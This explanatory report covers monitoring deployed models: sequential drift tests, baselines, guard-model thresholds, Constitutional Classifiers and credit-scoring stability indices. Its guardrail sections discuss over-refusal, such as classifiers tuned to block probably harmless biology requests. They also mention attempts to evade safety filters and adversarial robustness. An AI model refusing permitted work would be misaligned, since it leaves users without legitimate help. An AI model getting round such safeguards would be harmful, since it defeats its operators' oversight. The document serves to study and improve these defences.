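A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if an analyst runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. If the lender runs it every week on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm after n weeks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This chance is 40% after ten weeks and 93% after a year, and it approaches 100% as the tests continue.

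In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how often repeated testing causes false alarms on simulated streams of graded answers. One method compared the latest scores with the baseline after every new observation, using a 5% significance test each time. It raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. In the first dataset's streams with a real change, 16 of 60 first alerts came before the change. A test designed for continuous checking raised false alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams.

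One remedy is to divide the 5% among all future checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that this can make later checks extremely strict. If each check gets half the error allowance of the one before, the twentieth gets about 0.000005%, so almost no evidence would be strong enough to trigger an alert. Dividing the allowance more evenly helps, but the method still wastes evidence because it doesn't account for the overlap between successive tests.

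Sequential tests avoid the problem by keeping a running total of the evidence. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) explain these tests as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and, at each observation, bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the gambler's average wealth stays at £1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching £c is then at most 1/c. An alert set at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks.

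For the retailer's 5% limit on wrong answers, the gambler could double the money at each wrong answer and multiply it by 0.947 at each right one. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, or about 1. At 4%, the wealth tends to shrink, so the assistant that broke the simple limit one day in five would now have at most a 5% chance of ever triggering an alert. If the error rate rises to 10%, the wealth reaches £20 after about 160 graded answers on average, and at 20% it takes about 35. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* finds that a related method also has a shorter expected detection delay when a change increases a model's errors more.

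The method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) tests only for changes that make a model worse, an idea from Podkopaev and Ramdas.

Podkopaev and Ramdas choose in advance how large a rise in errors to tolerate. Their test raises an alert when

L_t > U_0 + tolerance,

where U_0 is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate before launch and L_t is a cautious lower estimate of the live error rate, valid at every check. In one simulation, they used 1,000 test cases, which put U_0 about 2.5 points above the measured error rate, and a tolerance of five points. A model with 10% errors in testing would then trigger an alert once L_t passed 17.5%.

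They also tried the test on a network that reads handwritten digits. They blurred some images, drew zigzags over others and moved the digits in a third set. Moving the digits was the only change that consistently raised errors beyond the tolerance, although it looked like the mildest change to a person. An alert on any change in the inputs could have gone off for all three.

This test needs true outcomes, which are often scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by having another model label most cases, then using a small set of true labels to estimate and correct that model's bias. The paper applies the method to a language model with an automated judge, among other systems. The guarantee holds even if the labelling model is poor, but each round still needs some true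 labels.

Prinster and colleagues' method adjusts to mild changes in the inputs. Their example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive, and the training data covered them well, the method gives similar past patients more weight and no alert is needed. If the patients are much older than any in the training data, or a new microbe makes children sicker, the method should raise an alert.

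### The limits of the guarantee

Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm can slow detection. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) compared a new sequential test with seven established drift detectors on 10,000 simulated streams. The new test raised false alarms in 3.8% of the streams and took an average of 77 observations to detect a sudden change. ADWIN, an older detector with no false-alarm guarantee over an unlimited stream, raised false alarms in 0.9% and took 27 observations. ADWIN was the better choice in this experiment, but each stream had only 2,500 observations before the change, and ADWIN's false alarms could add up over a longer run.

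Four of the other detectors raised false alarms in more than 90% of the streams. Farran had left them at their default settings, so the result is little evidence of how well they work after tuning, but it is a good reason to adjust a detector's settings before installing it.

A sequential test can also become slow after a long quiet period, because the gambler may have lost most of the money and has to win it back. To avoid this, operators can start a new test at every check and raise an alert when any of them reaches the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas explain that a 5% test then guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 checks apart on average. If the lender checks weekly and wants an average of at least ten years between false alarms, it must set each test at about 0.2%.

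The guarantees of many of these tests also assume that, without a fault, every order of the observations is equally likely. Refund counts break this assumption if one busy day tends to follow another.

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested such a monitor on a system that corrected forecasts of electricity, weather and traffic data. With a 5% limit, they expected at most about 7 of 135 runs to raise an alarm if the assumption held, but all 135 did. They had planted no faults in these runs, but the data may have changed naturally, so some alarms could have been correct.

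Two further experiments point to the broken assumption. The same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial scores that met the assumption. When the researchers ran artificial data without drift through the entire forecasting system, all 60 runs raised alarms, because the system's adjustments had made its scores depend on one another. The alarms also triggered resets that made one forecasting error about 12 times larger.

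Han and Qu recommend taking the exact monitor that will go live, running it on fault-free data for as long as it will operate, and counting the alarms. The lender could do this with past applications from a period that staff have already checked.

### Choosing the baseline

The lender's baseline comes from last year's applications, and live results may differ. *Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends collecting early production data over a period that includes busy times, quiet times and seasonal changes. An organisation should investigate any large gap between its pre-launch baseline and the live data before replacing one with the other. Otherwise, a fault present from the first day could become part of the new baseline.

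A small baseline makes the limits unreliable. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that a common way of estimating sigma from 25 small groups of measurements underestimates it about half the time, and by more than 10% about one time in ten. When the estimate is 10% too low, a limit meant to be at three sigma is really at 2.7 sigma, and false alarms come every 144 checks instead of every 370. The chapter recommends widening the limits to compensate. In its example with 100 baseline values, raising the multiplier from 2.94 to 3.38 gives 90% confidence that false alarms will be as rare as intended.

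Seasonal patterns need separate baselines. Suppose the assistant normally issues 140 refunds on Mondays and 100 on other days, with a standard deviation of 10 for each day of the week. If the retailer pools all the days, the mean is 106, the standard deviation rises to 17, and the upper three-sigma limit is 157. A Saturday with 150 refunds then triggers no alert, even though it is five sigma above a normal Saturday. With a separate baseline for each day of the week, the Saturday limit would be 130. A baseline for every hour of the week would be more precise, but after eight weeks each would rest on only eight values. A baseline for the January rush of returned Christmas presents needs data from earlier years.

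Pooling can also hide a decline limited to one topic. In Li's experiments, a monitor of average quality never detected such a decline at any of the three sampling rates tested, while separate monitors for each topic could. But more monitors bring more false alarms. Li tracked five aspects of quality across six topics, which required 30 tests. Keeping the overall false-alarm risk at 10% meant that the gambler's wealth in any one test had to reach £300, instead of £10, to trigger an alarm.

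Some operators use a moving baseline, such as the previous four weeks, so that the limits adapt automatically. A moving baseline can miss a slow decline. If the lender's approval rate falls by 0.3 points a week, each week's rate is 0.75 points below the average of the previous four, well inside a limit of 3.2 points. After a year, the rate has fallen by more than 15 points without an alert. With a fixed baseline, the rate would cross the limit in about the eleventh week.

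Farran's test has a related weakness because it compares new results with all earlier ones. As results from after a change accumulate, they start to look normal, so the test has to detect the change early. In Han and Qu's weather data, the largest error looked only mildly unusual because the preceding 250 values already included the disturbance that led to it.

### Recalibrating after an update

Updating a model can make its baseline obsolete. If the lender's new model is meant to approve 67% of applicants, its weekly approval rate will exceed the old upper limit of 67.2% and trigger an alert almost every other week. Before switching, the lender should run both versions on the same recent applications, check that the difference is intended, and set new limits.

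Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, shows how to decide whether a model needs a simple correction or a full review. Xu used data on 1.3 million loans from the US mortgage company Freddie Mac to study models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so a model's predictions may all be too low even though it still ranks the borrowers correctly. The lender can then adjust the overall level of the predictions. If the scores separate likely from unlikely early repayers less well than before, the lender needs to review the model.

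Xu therefore monitored the level and the strength of this relationship separately, and registered the tolerances and time periods before downloading the loan data. In the data from 2016 onward, the level monitor first raised an alert in January 2018, for both a model retrained every year and a copy frozen in 2015. The main test of the relationship stayed below its limit of 20 for both models. A more sensitive test detected that the relationship had weakened for the frozen model by April 2018 and strengthened for the retrained one by August 2019. In earlier data, the same test raised an alert in the month of the model's first yearly retraining, so an operator needs a record of updates to interpret such alerts.

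The main objection to recalibration is that it can hide a slow decline. Suppose a model starts with 90% accuracy, each update lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, and an alert fires only when accuracy falls a full point below the baseline. If the operator resets the baseline after each update, six updates bring accuracy down to 85.2% without an alert.

Keeping the launch baseline as well as the current one solves much of this problem. The current baseline helps detect sudden faults, and the launch baseline shows the total change since then. But a fixed baseline can mislead, because defaults rise in a recession whatever model the lender uses. The lender can allow for this by running a frozen copy of the original model on the same applicants, as Xu did, and comparing its errors with those of the current version.

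If an automated judge grades the assistant's answers, the retailer also has to consider whether the judge has changed, because an update to it can make a stable assistant look worse. Li's solution is to have the judge regularly regrade some answers from a fixed set that people have already graded. Since those answers never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge.

With 200 such answers, and the judge regrading one of them after every five new items, Li's method detected a real change of judge version in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. It never attributed the change to the assistant. With only 50 answers and one regraded after every twenty items, the method was too slow. When Li simulated a harsher judge, the method wrongly attributed the change to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. The fixed answers also need occasional replacement, because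 a grade that people gave under last year's returns policy may now be wrong.

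## Guardrails that check each request and answer

Suppose a customer writes to the retailer's assistant, "My kettle arrived cracked. Please refund the £90 to my card," and includes the order number and full card number. In a well-guarded system, the message, the assistant's answer and the refund go through five checks. Each check produces a score or a yes-or-no result, and a bad result triggers a fixed response.

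### Five checks on one message

Fixed rules on format and personal data come first. Software checks the message's length and attachments, and if an attachment is too large, it blocks the message and asks the user to try again. It also searches the message for strings of digits that could be a card number. Card numbers end in a check digit, which the software can recalculate from the other digits. If the result matches, the software replaces the number with a placeholder, so the real one never reaches the model or the logs. These rules are fast and cheap to run, but they make mistakes. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the check-digit test, so the rule will sometimes remove a parcel number that the assistant needs.

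Next, a guard model, a separate model that looks for harm or policy breaches, reads the request and usually the earlier messages too. Many guard models output only the word "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) shows how to get a score from such a model by reading the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as its first word. A complaint about a kettle should score close to 0. If the score exceeds the threshold, the retailer can refuse the request, ask the customer to rephrase it or pass the conversation to staff. Passing it to staff is better when an angry customer writes that the kettle "could have killed someone".

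The assistant then drafts an answer that offers a refund and mentions that customers have 60 days to return other items. A grounding check compares this draft with the policy documents that the search step found. Typically, another model splits the draft into separate claims and estimates how well the documents support each one. If the policy allows only 30 days, the claim about 60 days gets a low score, and the system asks the assistant for a new draft or hands the case to a person. The retailer should act on the lowest score, because an average could hide one wrong claim among nine correct ones. The check can't detect an error in the documents themselves. (The reliability of models that grade other models comes up in "Monitoring the quality of generated answers and agent work".)

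A guard model also checks the draft answer for harm. It needs to see the request too, because "Yes, you can use both together" is a fine answer about two discount codes but a dangerous one about two cleaning products. If the draft scores too high for harm, the system replaces it with a standard message or asks for a rewrite. Waiting for the complete draft delays every answer. Checking the text as it appears is faster, but the customer may already have read the beginning when the guard stops the rest.

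The last check concerns permission to act. Ordinary software compares the proposed refund's order number, amount and destination, and the identity of the logged-in customer, with the retailer's records. It allows the refund if the order belongs to this customer, nobody has refunded it already, and the amount is within both the price and the assistant's own limit. With a limit of £100, the £90 refund goes through, while a £250 refund waits for a member of staff. This check has to run outside the language model so that nothing in the conversation can change the limit. The assistant should confirm the refund only once the payment has succeeded, or it will confirm some refunds that staff later refuse.

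Companies can build permission checks once and share them between agents. MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails* describes an emerging approach in which a common platform logs what agents do, controls what they can access and escalates decisions to people. The article draws on interviews by researchers at the MIT Center for Information Systems Research with 48 leaders at 28 organisations.

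If each of the five checks wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless messages, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop about 2.5%. A harmless conversation of ten messages then has a 22% chance of at least one interruption.

### Choosing the score threshold

To choose a threshold for a guard model, staff label a set of messages as harmful or harmless, run the guard on all of them, and count the errors at different thresholds. Here is an invented result for 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless messages:

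| Flag if the score is at least | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 0.05% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 30 more harmful messages in this set but also flags 150 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is, as in the rule for weighing errors under "How alert thresholds are set". The 0.05% figure is based on only five messages, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.12%.

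Harmful examples are often scarce, so some developers set the threshold using only harmless ones. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails that compare texts for similarity, researchers scored 192 legitimate replies from AI agents and chose a threshold that flagged at most three. They fixed this rule before collecting the data, so they could not adjust it to make the results look better. The measured false-alarm rate was below 2%, but with so few replies, the actual rate could be above 4%.

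Requests and answers can have different thresholds. The developers of the guard model *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) used 0.5 for requests and 0.8 for answers.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators and found all of them overconfident, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of harm. A standard correction, rescaling the scores with a single number, reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but did not change which items the models flagged or how they ranked them.

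Even corrected scores depend on how common harm is in the test data. About half of Hu's items were harmful, and in that set a message with a well-calibrated score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being harmful. If only one message in 10,000 is harmful in real use, the chance for the same message falls to about 0.09%.

### When harmful messages are rare

A chatbot service might handle 10 million messages a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. A guard with the rates in the middle row of the table would catch 95% of the harmful messages and flag 0.5% of the harmless ones.

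- Harmful messages: 1,000, of which the guard catches 950 and misses 50.
- Harmless messages: 9,999,000, of which the guard flags about 50,000.
- Share of flags that are right: 950 / 50,950, or about 1.9%.

The guard wrongly flags only one harmless message in 200, but there are so many harmless messages that false flags far outnumber correct ones. If a person spent one minute on each flag, the service would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would cut the false flags to about 5,000 and make 14% of all flags correct, but the guard would miss 180 harmful messages a day instead of 50.

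Automatic blocking avoids the reviewers' wages and puts the cost on users. At the original threshold, the service blocks about 53 harmless messages for every harmful one it stops. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if letting one harmful message through is at least 53 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That is easy to accept for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, and hard to accept for swearing. Nor should the service suspend an account over a single flag when 98% of flags are wrong. (The review of accounts comes up under "Monitoring how the system is used".)

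The same problem affects other automatic checks. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that look for faulty citations in research papers. If 2% of citations are faulty, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. Some other models caught at least 89% of the faulty citations, but an even smaller share of their flags were correct. Ranking such tools by their share of correct flags gives the same order whatever the true error rate. A buyer can therefore use a published ranking, but has to recalculate the share of correct flags for the error rate they expect.

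### A cheap check before an expensive one

The chatbot service could put a first check that costs less to run in front of its guard. Suppose this check flags 98% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones. Only flagged messages would go on to the guard. They would not be blocked automatically, because blocking that many harmless messages would be intolerable. The guard would then check about 501,000 messages a day instead of 10 million, including 980 of the 1,000 harmful ones.

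If the two checks make independent mistakes, the guard correctly flags 931 messages and wrongly flags about 2,500. The share of flags that are correct rises from 1.9% to 27%, while the overall catch rate falls only from 95% to 93%. The service can also use a larger and more accurate guard, because the guard checks only a twentieth of the traffic.

The assumption that the two checks make mistakes independently may be wrong. A harmless message about killing weeds, for example, might trigger both for the same reason. In the worst case, the first check sends on every harmless message that the guard would flag, so all 50,000 false alarms remain and the service saves computing time without making its flags more accurate. Two checks that work in different ways are less likely to make the same mistakes.

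### Refusals and costs in production

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Engineers train them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of the first version on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that Anthropic reported was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

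*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes while it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computation, so it can check every exchange as the answer appears. During training, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that a single odd word would not trigger a flag.

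When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate guard model reads the request and the answer together. The system combines the two raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the guard. In a month-long shadow run on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges went to the guard, and the system flagged five for refusal.

The researchers compared four designs:

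| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Older design: separate guards for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Most of the final reduction in compute came from changing the first stage. In the design with two guards, the small one used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, but accounted for 77% of the total because it had to process every exchange. Replacing it with a probe removed nearly all of that. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's extra compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

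The evidence for fewer refusals is weaker. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the researchers' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two other designs refused less than the final one. Like any block rate, the 0.05% includes correct refusals and doesn't count harmful content that got through.

Cunningham and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether different safeguards make the same mistakes. On a set of attempts to get round the safeguards, two guard models' scores agreed more closely than the scores of the probe and a guard model. Combining the probe with a guard model worked better than combining two guard models.

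These figures also show that a threshold can flag a very different share of real traffic than of test data. The researchers had set the first two designs in the table to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused at about three-quarters of that rate and the other at less than half.

### Comparisons of open guard models

Most organisations can't use Anthropic's internal classifiers on their own models, so they choose from guard models that anyone can download. Hu compared four of these with six general-purpose models on about 1,200 items from six public safety tests. The general-purpose models flagged 33% of harmless items on average, and all four guards flagged fewer. But Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of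 the items it missed were outside its stated coverage.

A single accuracy figure hides such differences. One general-purpose model in Hu's study flagged 85% of harmless items, while another missed 54% of harmful ones. *Exstill* (2026) gives a similar example for guard models, based on 72,229 items in six languages. The researchers' own guard, Polyglot-DC2-Guard, scored within about one point of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-4B on F1, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are right. Yet Polyglot-DC2-Guard flagged 9.8% of harmless content, less than half Qwen3Guard-4B's rate. A buyer should repeat the test, because the researchers have an interest in their own guard doing well.

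The kind of mistake a guard tends to make can change from one test to the next. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, found that ShieldGemma models caught a large share of harmful items but were often wrong when they flagged something. In Hu's tests, however, ShieldGemma's main weakness was missing harmful items. Guards can also produce extreme results on unfamiliar subjects. On harmless material based on California's rules for lawyers, *Poly-Guard* (2025) measured false-alarm rates of about 90% for Llama Guard 2, 63% for Llama Guard 4 and zero for two ShieldGemma models. A zero rate alone doesn't show that a guard works well, because a guard that never flags anything would also have no false alarms.

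Public test scores may overstate how well guards perform if the guards saw similar material in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten guards from seven organisations and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that did not come from public tests. The researchers suggest that test questions may have leaked into the guards' training data, but the drop doesn't prove this because the new prompts may also have been harder.

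The retailer therefore needs its own test set. It could collect a few thousand ordinary customer messages, add examples of what it wants to block, and run two or three guards on them before choosing one.

### Other languages and unfamiliar policies

Some guards perform much worse outside English. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), from the makers of a guardrail platform, compares guards' F1 scores on model answers in different languages. Llama Guard 4 scored 66.4 in English and 46.8 in Arabic, and WildGuard scored 74.5 and 44.4. Qwen3Guard-4B, at its strict setting, scored about 79 in both. Buyers can therefore avoid this weakness by choosing a different guard.

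Guardrails also need testing on local varieties of English. *Lost in Localization* (2025) tested commercial and open guardrails on Singapore's languages. On Singlish, the local form of English, Amazon's Bedrock guardrail had an F1 score of 71.2 for hateful content but only 27.2 for self-harm.

Guards that check an agent's steps can have the same problem. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that translation changed some of the verdicts of small guard models. The most advanced general models showed no such effect once the researchers accounted for verdicts that change even without translation. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a test for humanitarian work, found that English and Farsi answers received different scores under identical policies, so a custom policy does not guarantee equal treatment.

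An unfamiliar policy can be a bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar language. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, drew rules from 17 regulatory sources and wrote test cases for them in 13 language settings. They used simple requests, harder requests with more realistic local detail, and answers close to the line between allowed and forbidden. The table gives the share of violations that four of the 11 existing guards caught:

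| Guard model | Simple requests | Harder requests | Answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 44% | 4% | 3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, given the rule | 94% | 72% | 44% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can read a policy the operator writes, and the researchers gave it the relevant rule with each item. The other three guards in the table look for fixed categories of harm. On six older multilingual tests of more familiar harms, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard-8B had almost the same average F1 score, 0.71 and 0.69. This suggests the large gap in the table comes mostly from the new rules. But gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 27% of the harmless simple requests, compared with 6% for Qwen3Guard-8B.

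Zhao and colleagues also built a competing guard, trained it on data from the same project, and reported that it outperformed the others. A label counted as correct if at least four of five AI models agreed on it, and human annotators agreed with those labels 81.6% of the time. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, but *LPG* (2026), which also introduced a competing guard, likewise found that guards with fixed categories do much worse when the policy changes.

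A guard trained to detect hate and violence will probably miss a discount that the retailer's assistant invents. The retailer needs a guard that accepts a written policy, or a simple rule that compares each offer with the current list of promotions.

### When a guardrail itself fails

A guard model can crash, take too long or return something the software can't interpret. The operator has to decide in advance whether to let the message through unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed). In Hu's study, the software failed to interpret two of 8,388 outputs from the language models. At 10 million messages a day, the same rate would produce about 2,400 failures a day.

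Suppose the chatbot service's guard stops working for ten minutes, during which about 69,000 messages arrive, about seven of them harmful. If the system fails open, it processes the harmful messages along with the rest, whereas if it fails closed, all 69,000 go unanswered. Most operators would accept seven harmful messages if they contained rude language, but might reasonably stop the service if the messages asked for help with weapons.

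The retailer can choose separately what happens when each check fails. A refund should wait whenever the permission check is down, because money is hard to recover and a short delay does little harm. If the guard on requests fails, the assistant can still answer questions about opening hours from approved text while refunds and account changes wait. If the grounding check fails, the assistant can show the customer the policy document instead of its own summary.

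A backup is often better than either extreme. The system might retry the guard once, then switch to a smaller guard with a lower threshold, and pass the conversation to staff if that fails too. The operator should log every message that went through unchecked and monitor the count. Otherwise, a guard that fails open may stay broken for weeks, because customers still get answers and nobody complains.

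### Over-blocking harmless users

Anthropic accepted many false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A flagged request went to a less capable model, and the user was notified. This is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer and knows why it may be worse.

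Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. With a wide margin, fewer dangerous requests get through when the classifier makes a small mistake. The margin also gives some protection against people who try to evade the filter, although Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. Later that month, the company added a classifier to close a reported gap, which led to more false alarms in routine programming.

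At launch, the safeguards blocked almost all questions about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Retraining was meant to help it distinguish a question about a blood test from one about altering a virus, whereas a higher threshold would have let through more of both. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model fell by about 85%, and the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and professional research requests.

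False alarms can drive customers away. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of interventions by its safeguards. *TWGuard* likewise reports that false alarms in live use made its developers' service noticeably worse for users and more expensive to maintain.

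If the retailer's guard flags 0.5% of all messages but 8% of those about kitchen knives, knife buyers get much worse service, so the retailer should count blocks by topic and language. It can also give customers a button to report mistaken blocks. The reports provide labelled examples for the next threshold test, but they will be incomplete because many customers will shop elsewhere instead of reporting a block.

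## Monitoring predictive performance when outcomes arrive late

A lender has to wait 12 months to find out whether borrowers default within 12 months. Banks usually define default as three missed payments in that period (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). A lender that approves 64% of 2,000 weekly applications makes more than 66,000 loans in a year, and the model it uses may have stopped working in the first month.

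The lender can get earlier evidence in stages. Data checks run before the model scores an application. After about a week, the lender has enough applications to compare inputs and scores with the baseline, and to estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities. The last stage measures performance and is the only one that uses what borrowers actually did.

### Checking the data first

Suppose a payroll supplier starts sending monthly income instead of annual income. An applicant who earns £30,000 a year now appears to earn £2,500. A rule that income must be between £0 and £500,000 accepts all these records, but a check on the day's median income reveals the change within hours.

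The lender therefore needs rules for single applications and checks on whole batches. A rule can hold an application with a negative loan amount until someone corrects it. A batch check compares the share of missing values, the median of each input and the age of the credit records with their baselines. Naveed and colleagues also list training-serving skew, where the live software calculates an input differently from the software that prepared the training data. The lender can detect this skew by running the same applications through both programs and comparing the results.

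Missing data is harder to detect if software fills the gaps before the check runs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music-streaming service whose software records zero activity for users it fails to match to their listening records. A check for missing values would miss these errors, so the service has to count zeros too.

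The amount of bad data is a poor measure of how much it harms predictions. According to Leest and colleagues, losing a whole group of columns may have little effect, while a short delay in updating one important input can make predictions much worse. Before launch, the lender can corrupt one input at a time in past data with known outcomes and measure how much accuracy falls. It can then set the tightest limits on the faults that reduce accuracy most.

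Data can also change in meaning while remaining complete and correctly formatted. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new credit company checks everyone's record for a marketing campaign, every potential customer gains an enquiry and some appear riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed.

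### The population stability index

Lenders usually measure drift with the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst divides the baseline applicants into bands, often ten of equal size, and finds the share of recent applicants in each band. The index is

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i),

where a_i is the recent share in band i, e_i is the baseline share and ln is the natural logarithm. A band whose share hasn't changed adds zero, and any other band adds a positive amount.

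Suppose each of ten score bands held 10% of the baseline applicants. The two riskiest bands now hold 15% each, the two safest hold 5% each, and the rest are unchanged. Each of the riskiest bands adds 0.05 × ln(1.5), or 0.020, and each of the safest adds −0.05 × ln(0.5), or 0.035. The total is 0.11. The same shift towards the safest bands would also total 0.11, so the analyst has to look at the bands to find out whether risk rose or fell.

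Many lenders take no action when the population stability index is below 0.1, investigate between 0.1 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model above 0.25. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these limits to E. M. Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring, which also introduced the index's name. Lewis used the limits in an example and did not derive them from a statistical test. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people apply them without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

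Both kinds of error depend heavily on sample size. If nothing has changed, the PSI of two samples of n applicants each behaves approximately like 2/n times a chi-square variable, a standard statistical quantity whose average here is the number of bands minus one. With ten bands, that gives:

| Applicants in each sample | Average PSI with no change | Chance of exceeding 0.1 | Value exceeded 5% of the time |
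|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.3% | 0.068 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | practically zero | 0.017 |
| 100,000 | 0.00018 | practically zero | 0.00034 |

A small lender with 200 applicants in each sample would investigate about a third of the time even if nothing had changed. With 100,000 in each, a PSI as high as 0.001 would occur by chance only about once in ten million comparisons. If the two riskiest bands then grew from 10% to 12% each and the two safest shrank to 8% each, the PSI would be 0.016. That is almost 50 times the value in the last column, so the change is certainly real, but under the usual rule it would be too small to act on.

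Potgieter and colleagues simulated the decision to rebuild a model by comparing samples with a fixed baseline of ten equal categories. With 50 borrowers and no real change, the population stability index (PSI) reached 0.25, the limit for rebuilding, in 24% of samples. With a real shift and a true PSI of 0.1, the measured PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500. A true PSI of 0.1 is at the bottom of the range for investigation and well below the limit for rebuilding, so the 0.03% result isn't necessarily a failure.

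### Why large samples make small changes look serious

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has the opposite weakness, in that it flags very small differences when samples are large. It compares the share of each sample at or below every value and takes the largest gap. With two samples of n applicants each, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is 13.6 percentage points for samples of 200 but only 0.6 points for samples of 100,000.

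Du Pisanie and colleagues tested a change in the share of male clients from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 people in each sample. The p-value was 0.15%, meaning that a gap this large would rarely occur by chance, so the test rejected the hypothesis that the population was stable. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001, and few lenders would want an alert about a change this small.

Potgieter and colleagues ran a version of the test on 14 samples of 500 to 10,000 borrowers, using data from a large South African financial company. They used red for the most serious result, amber for a milder one and green for no significant change. Twelve samples came out red, two amber and none green.

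A proposed alternative to the population stability index (PSI) is based on the largest change that the lender will tolerate in any category, with limits that also depend on the sample size. In one example, 10,000 borrowers fell into 20 categories with an expected 500 in each, but two categories held only 150 and 170. The PSI was 0.106, barely enough for an investigation, while the new statistic indicated that the model needed rebuilding.

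However, the recommended tolerance shrinks as the sample grows, so part of the problem returns. In another example with 10,000 borrowers, the statistic again indicated a rebuild, although no category had changed by more than 0.72 percentage points. The formula is only a recommendation, so a lender could base the tolerance on expected losses instead.

For a report to managers, du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler figure, the overlap between the two distributions. The analyst takes the smaller of the two shares in each band and adds these up across all bands. In the earlier example with a PSI of 0.11, the overlap is 90%.

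### Drift without worse predictions, and worse predictions without drift

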